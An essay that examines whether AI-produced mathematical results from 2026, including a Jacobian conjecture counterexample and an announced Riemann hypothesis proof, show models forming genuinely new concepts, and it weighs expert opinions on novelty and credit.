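The search for a missing training method matters much less if today's systems can already form useful new concepts. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts because experts can usually tell which ideas in a proof come from earlier work.

### Tests set in advance

When readers of Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay on AGI asked what would change his mind, one suggested a language model that solves a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people find compelling and useful. He replied that new definitions are easy to produce, since a short program can print thousands, but that it would be different if a model had discovered one of the usual ways to define curvature before any person did. Curvature measures how sharply something bends. Mathematicians first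 applied it to curves and surfaces, and Einstein later used it to describe gravity.

Another reader proposed that a model's concept should count if, within three years, more than 10% of the people in some field used it or it appeared in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed that his view predicted this wouldn't happen, apart from marginal cases in which a model helped people find a concept. He set a higher bar for believing that AGI was much closer. A model would have to produce concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs new ones. He later allowed that models might form some concepts in a limited way, perhaps where feedback is fast, but said that large numbers of good ones would still surprise him.

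Adoption is easy to check but takes time, and in early December 2026 the oldest of the major results was about six months old and the most important were about two weeks old. Benson-Tilsen's standard is hard to apply because few mathematicians ever introduce an idea as widely used as curvature. A model that introduced no such idea in a year might still match most mathematicians.

### Points one unit apart

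In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid does better, because some numbers are the sum of two squares in more than one way. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about eight pairs per point. Larger numbers can be sums of squares in more ways, so the best grids have slightly more pairs per point as n grows.

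Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart stays below n^1.01 once n is large enough, and that the same holds for any other exponent above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The disproof means that for some exponent above 1, there are arrangements that exceed the bound for arbitrarily large n.

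Erdős had already framed this problem in terms of points, distances and counts. A better arrangement of points disproved the conjecture, but an arrangement is an example rather than a concept. The method for building it could still become a concept in the working sense if mathematicians found that it also solved other problems.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space at a small scale. The conjecture was that such a map also never sends two different points to the same place.

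In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a short calculation, but finding the formula was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 terms in the determinant have to cancel. A degree-seven map has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

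Mathematicians have since explained the formula in terms of multiplying polynomials. The cubic (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3), for example, can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. The map that multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

At a small scale, though, the map can be reversed. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so the linear factor's root can still be identified, provided that it doesn't coincide with another. A quantity called the resultant is zero exactly when the two factors share a root. Tao requires the resultant to equal 1, which keeps the factors from sharing a root. This requirement also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other, which would give the same product.

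The pairs that meet this condition form a curved four-dimensional set, but the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao therefore also fixes one coefficient of the cubic. If the factors are as + bt and cs² + dst + et², the two conditions are:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

When a isn't zero, the second equation gives d in terms of a, b and c, and the first then gives e. When a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Together, these solutions form a set that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Apart from changes of coordinates, there are three ways to make this cut, and only this one works. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

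Polynomial multiplication and resultants are old, but using them together to keep the roots apart while leaving three choices of linear factor is new. This fits the view that most new ideas are recombinations. But the published formula doesn't show whether Fable found it by combining them, since the geometric explanation came afterward. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, offers another explanation, but it accounts only for which products of variables appear in the formula, not for their coefficients.

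Early follow-up work checked or explained the counterexample rather than applying it elsewhere. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. If the same trick helped with the two-dimensional problem, or with an unrelated question about polynomials, there would be more reason to call it a new concept.

### Old definitions and old techniques

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster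 than any fixed power of the table's size.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The classes VP and VNP date from the late 1970s, so the statement of the theorem contains no new concept, but the proofs might. Proofs of this kind often identify a property that every easy calculation has and the hard one lacks. If a model defined a new property like this, researchers could try it on related problems, including P versus NP. The proofs are too recent for researchers to know whether they contain one that helps with other problems.

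The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the algorithm.

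The researchers gave up credit they might have claimed, which is good evidence about where the ideas came from. It doesn't show whether any of those ideas is a new concept. An algorithm may contain a new way of organizing data that programmers can use elsewhere, or it may arrange familiar steps in a better order.

AI-assisted searches have found elliptic curves of record rank without using new concepts. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A simple geometric rule usually turns two solutions in which x and y are fractions into another such solution. The curve's rank measures how many independent solutions are needed to generate the rest. Between August and November 2026, these searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique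 Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They haven't settled whether ranks have an upper limit.

AI systems also extended existing approaches to the equations of fluid flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is about whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved this possible for the Navier–Stokes equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster obtained similar results for other fluid equations with significant help from AI. Tao (2026) described their work as an extension of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, which adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The larger motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate, then a new set of finer ripples repeats the process. Earlier versions of the method needed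 an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth.

By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had also produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. The proof constructs an approximate solution on a computer and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called this one of the expected approaches. Completing a known approach can be extremely difficult, but it is mainly evidence of skill with concepts that people already had.

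### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers. It says that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part 1/2. These zeros matter because each one contributes a wave to the distribution of the primes. If a zero had real part 0.6, its wave would have a height of roughly x^0.6 near the number x. When x is a trillion, that is about 16 million, compared with 1 million for a real part of 1/2.

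In August 2026, someone asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it proved at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. The proof drew on decades of work by mathematicians. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. On November 20, Alpöge announced a complete proof he had found with Claude.

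The proof also covers a family of related functions. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit for certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. It holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to a million.
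2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sums over this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in symmetrical pairs around 1/2, so none can lie below it either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first step is the difficult one, and it contains the most promising candidates for a new concept.

According to Alpöge, the first step is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, for number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument limits the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts as 10 zeros, there can be at most 10 points. Mathematicians detect this repetition, called multiplicity, by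 taking derivatives. Whole numbers don't have derivatives in the same sense, so it is hard to find a counterpart for them.

Alpöge says that new ideas from a simplified version of the problem led him and Claude to investigate theta lifts. A theta lift takes a highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, and produces another with a different group of symmetries. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades. Claude suggested linking them in a chain, with each lift standing in for one repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

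The chain of lifts is probably the strongest example of concept formation among these results. With it, a mathematician can treat repeated zeros and theta lifts as versions of the same thing and infer a new fact, how long the chain must be. It also resembles the kind of analogy Benson-Tilsen looks for, one that applies a rich set of ideas to an unfamiliar field.

The evidence about who formed the concept is weaker. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. He says he had already guided the work to the right setting, and doesn't make clear who had the new ideas in the simplified version. He also warns that where Claude knew more than he did, he was roughly paraphrasing an AI-written summary that might make no sense.

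### Extracting ideas from 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. He said he had held back the written version because it was over 250,000 pages long, but later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

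On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the checks that both versions passed. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages in draft by November 22. The draft works through the simplest case in full and reduces the main inequality to 13 assumptions, which it doesn't yet prove outright.

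This is a kind of reuse, but the goal is still the same set of theorems. A mathematician looking for a new concept could start with the definitions in the shorter version that support many later steps. If one of them also simplified the proof of some other theorem, it would nearly pass the first reader's test. The number of definitions alone would be little evidence of a new concept, as with the program that prints thousands of them.

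When a result comes with both a written proof and a Lean proof, the two may not correspond. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper that found this mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about fluids. Someone who studies the written proof for its ideas may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

### How mathematicians judge the novelty

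Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026, before the proof appeared, Tao said a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he said that AI still couldn't tackle it. Zador reports that the proof required no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians could tell at the time.

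The second possibility, a new connection, fits the proof better. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, used software to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because the software relied largely on the names of files and results. An unnecessarily long proof may also use fields it doesn't need.

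Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof may not be "technically innovative" because it is so long and because nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. Length is weak evidence here, since he relied on the figure of 250,000 pages and a much shorter version appeared three days later. The lack of general lessons is a better reason for doubt, but he was writing only two days after the announcement.

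*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move seemed strange to experts at first, but they came to see it as brilliant. The comparison is apt in one respect, because people may recognize an idea's value only after they have studied it. They haven't yet done so with this proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

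On September 11, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Their statement gives a good reason not to treat a list of solved problems as a list of new ideas, though it doesn't show that models can't form concepts.

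A week earlier, Tao (2026) had described how a solution could even slow the search for new ideas. Whether fluid equations break down has little direct practical use, because engineers can already simulate fluids well. Mathematicians value the question largely because work on it can lead to further advances. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could answer it in a way that stopped it from leading to such advances. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he also called for more credit for people who explain results and find each theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

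Human mathematicians also write long, confusing first proofs, and others sometimes identify the main concept years later. So if mathematicians haven't agreed that a two-week-old proof contains a new concept, that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Byrnes's remark of March 2026

Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, despite their achievements. He took this as support for his view that a model can't build a new field of ideas while its weights are fixed.

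Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described tests of the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, thought that an expert might have found any one of the improvements by spending enough time on it.

The Riemann proof weakens Byrnes's remark but doesn't refute it. If mathematicians find chains of theta lifts useful for other problems, Claude will have helped produce the kind of conceptual frame he said was missing. The other results are weaker evidence against him because the ingredients identified so far are mostly older definitions and methods, though experts are still studying some of the proofs.

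Alpöge's account also raises a problem for Byrnes's theory. The work started in early October and took about six weeks, and some of its ideas depended on earlier new ones. Alpöge and Claude first imitated a zero that repeats twice, then added lifts to imitate more repetitions. That looks like building on new ideas, which Byrnes doubts a model with fixed weights can do to any depth. But Alpöge was learning throughout and could carry his understanding from one session to the next. He says Claude was far ahead of him near the end, in an area he hadn't mastered, so his memory probably doesn't explain all of the progress. A system that did similar work over several weeks without an expert would test the theory much more clearly.

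### Which part of the system deserves the credit

Even if a model clearly learned a new concept, outsiders couldn't trace it to one stage of training, because AI companies keep most of their methods secret and haven't released several of the models involved. Outsiders also can't tell how much the software around the model contributed, since it can run many copies of the model at once and send failed proofs back for another attempt.

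Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of a Claude agent working for three and a half hours in August on the zeros of the zeta function. Another copy of Claude had given the agent an idea to develop. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way to reach a result its instructions hadn't suggested. The transcript omits the agent's private reasoning, so it doesn't fully show why the agent changed direction.

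The amount of human guidance also varied widely. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes. OpenAI's results make it harder to argue that models always need an expert's guidance, though Marcus may still be right that Claude couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself.

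In nearly all these cases, people chose the problem. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. A famous problem already has its definitions, and generations of mathematicians have judged it worth solving. Someone opening a new field has to decide what to define and what to ask before there is a theorem to prove.

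It can also be hard to tell who chose the approach. Buckmaster had been working on the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that allows a smooth outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He thought a model given only the general problem would be unlikely to settle on that version within a few days. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that there were rumors about the origins of OpenAI's proof and that the company denied all the allegations.

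Mathematics also has an advantage many fields lack, because a program can check a finished proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. A new definition is harder to test, because Lean can confirm that a theorem about it is true but not that the definition will still be useful in 10 years. Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by letting a system choose its own definitions in a little-studied area, then giving them to mathematicians and measuring whether the definitions help solve problems the system had never seen.
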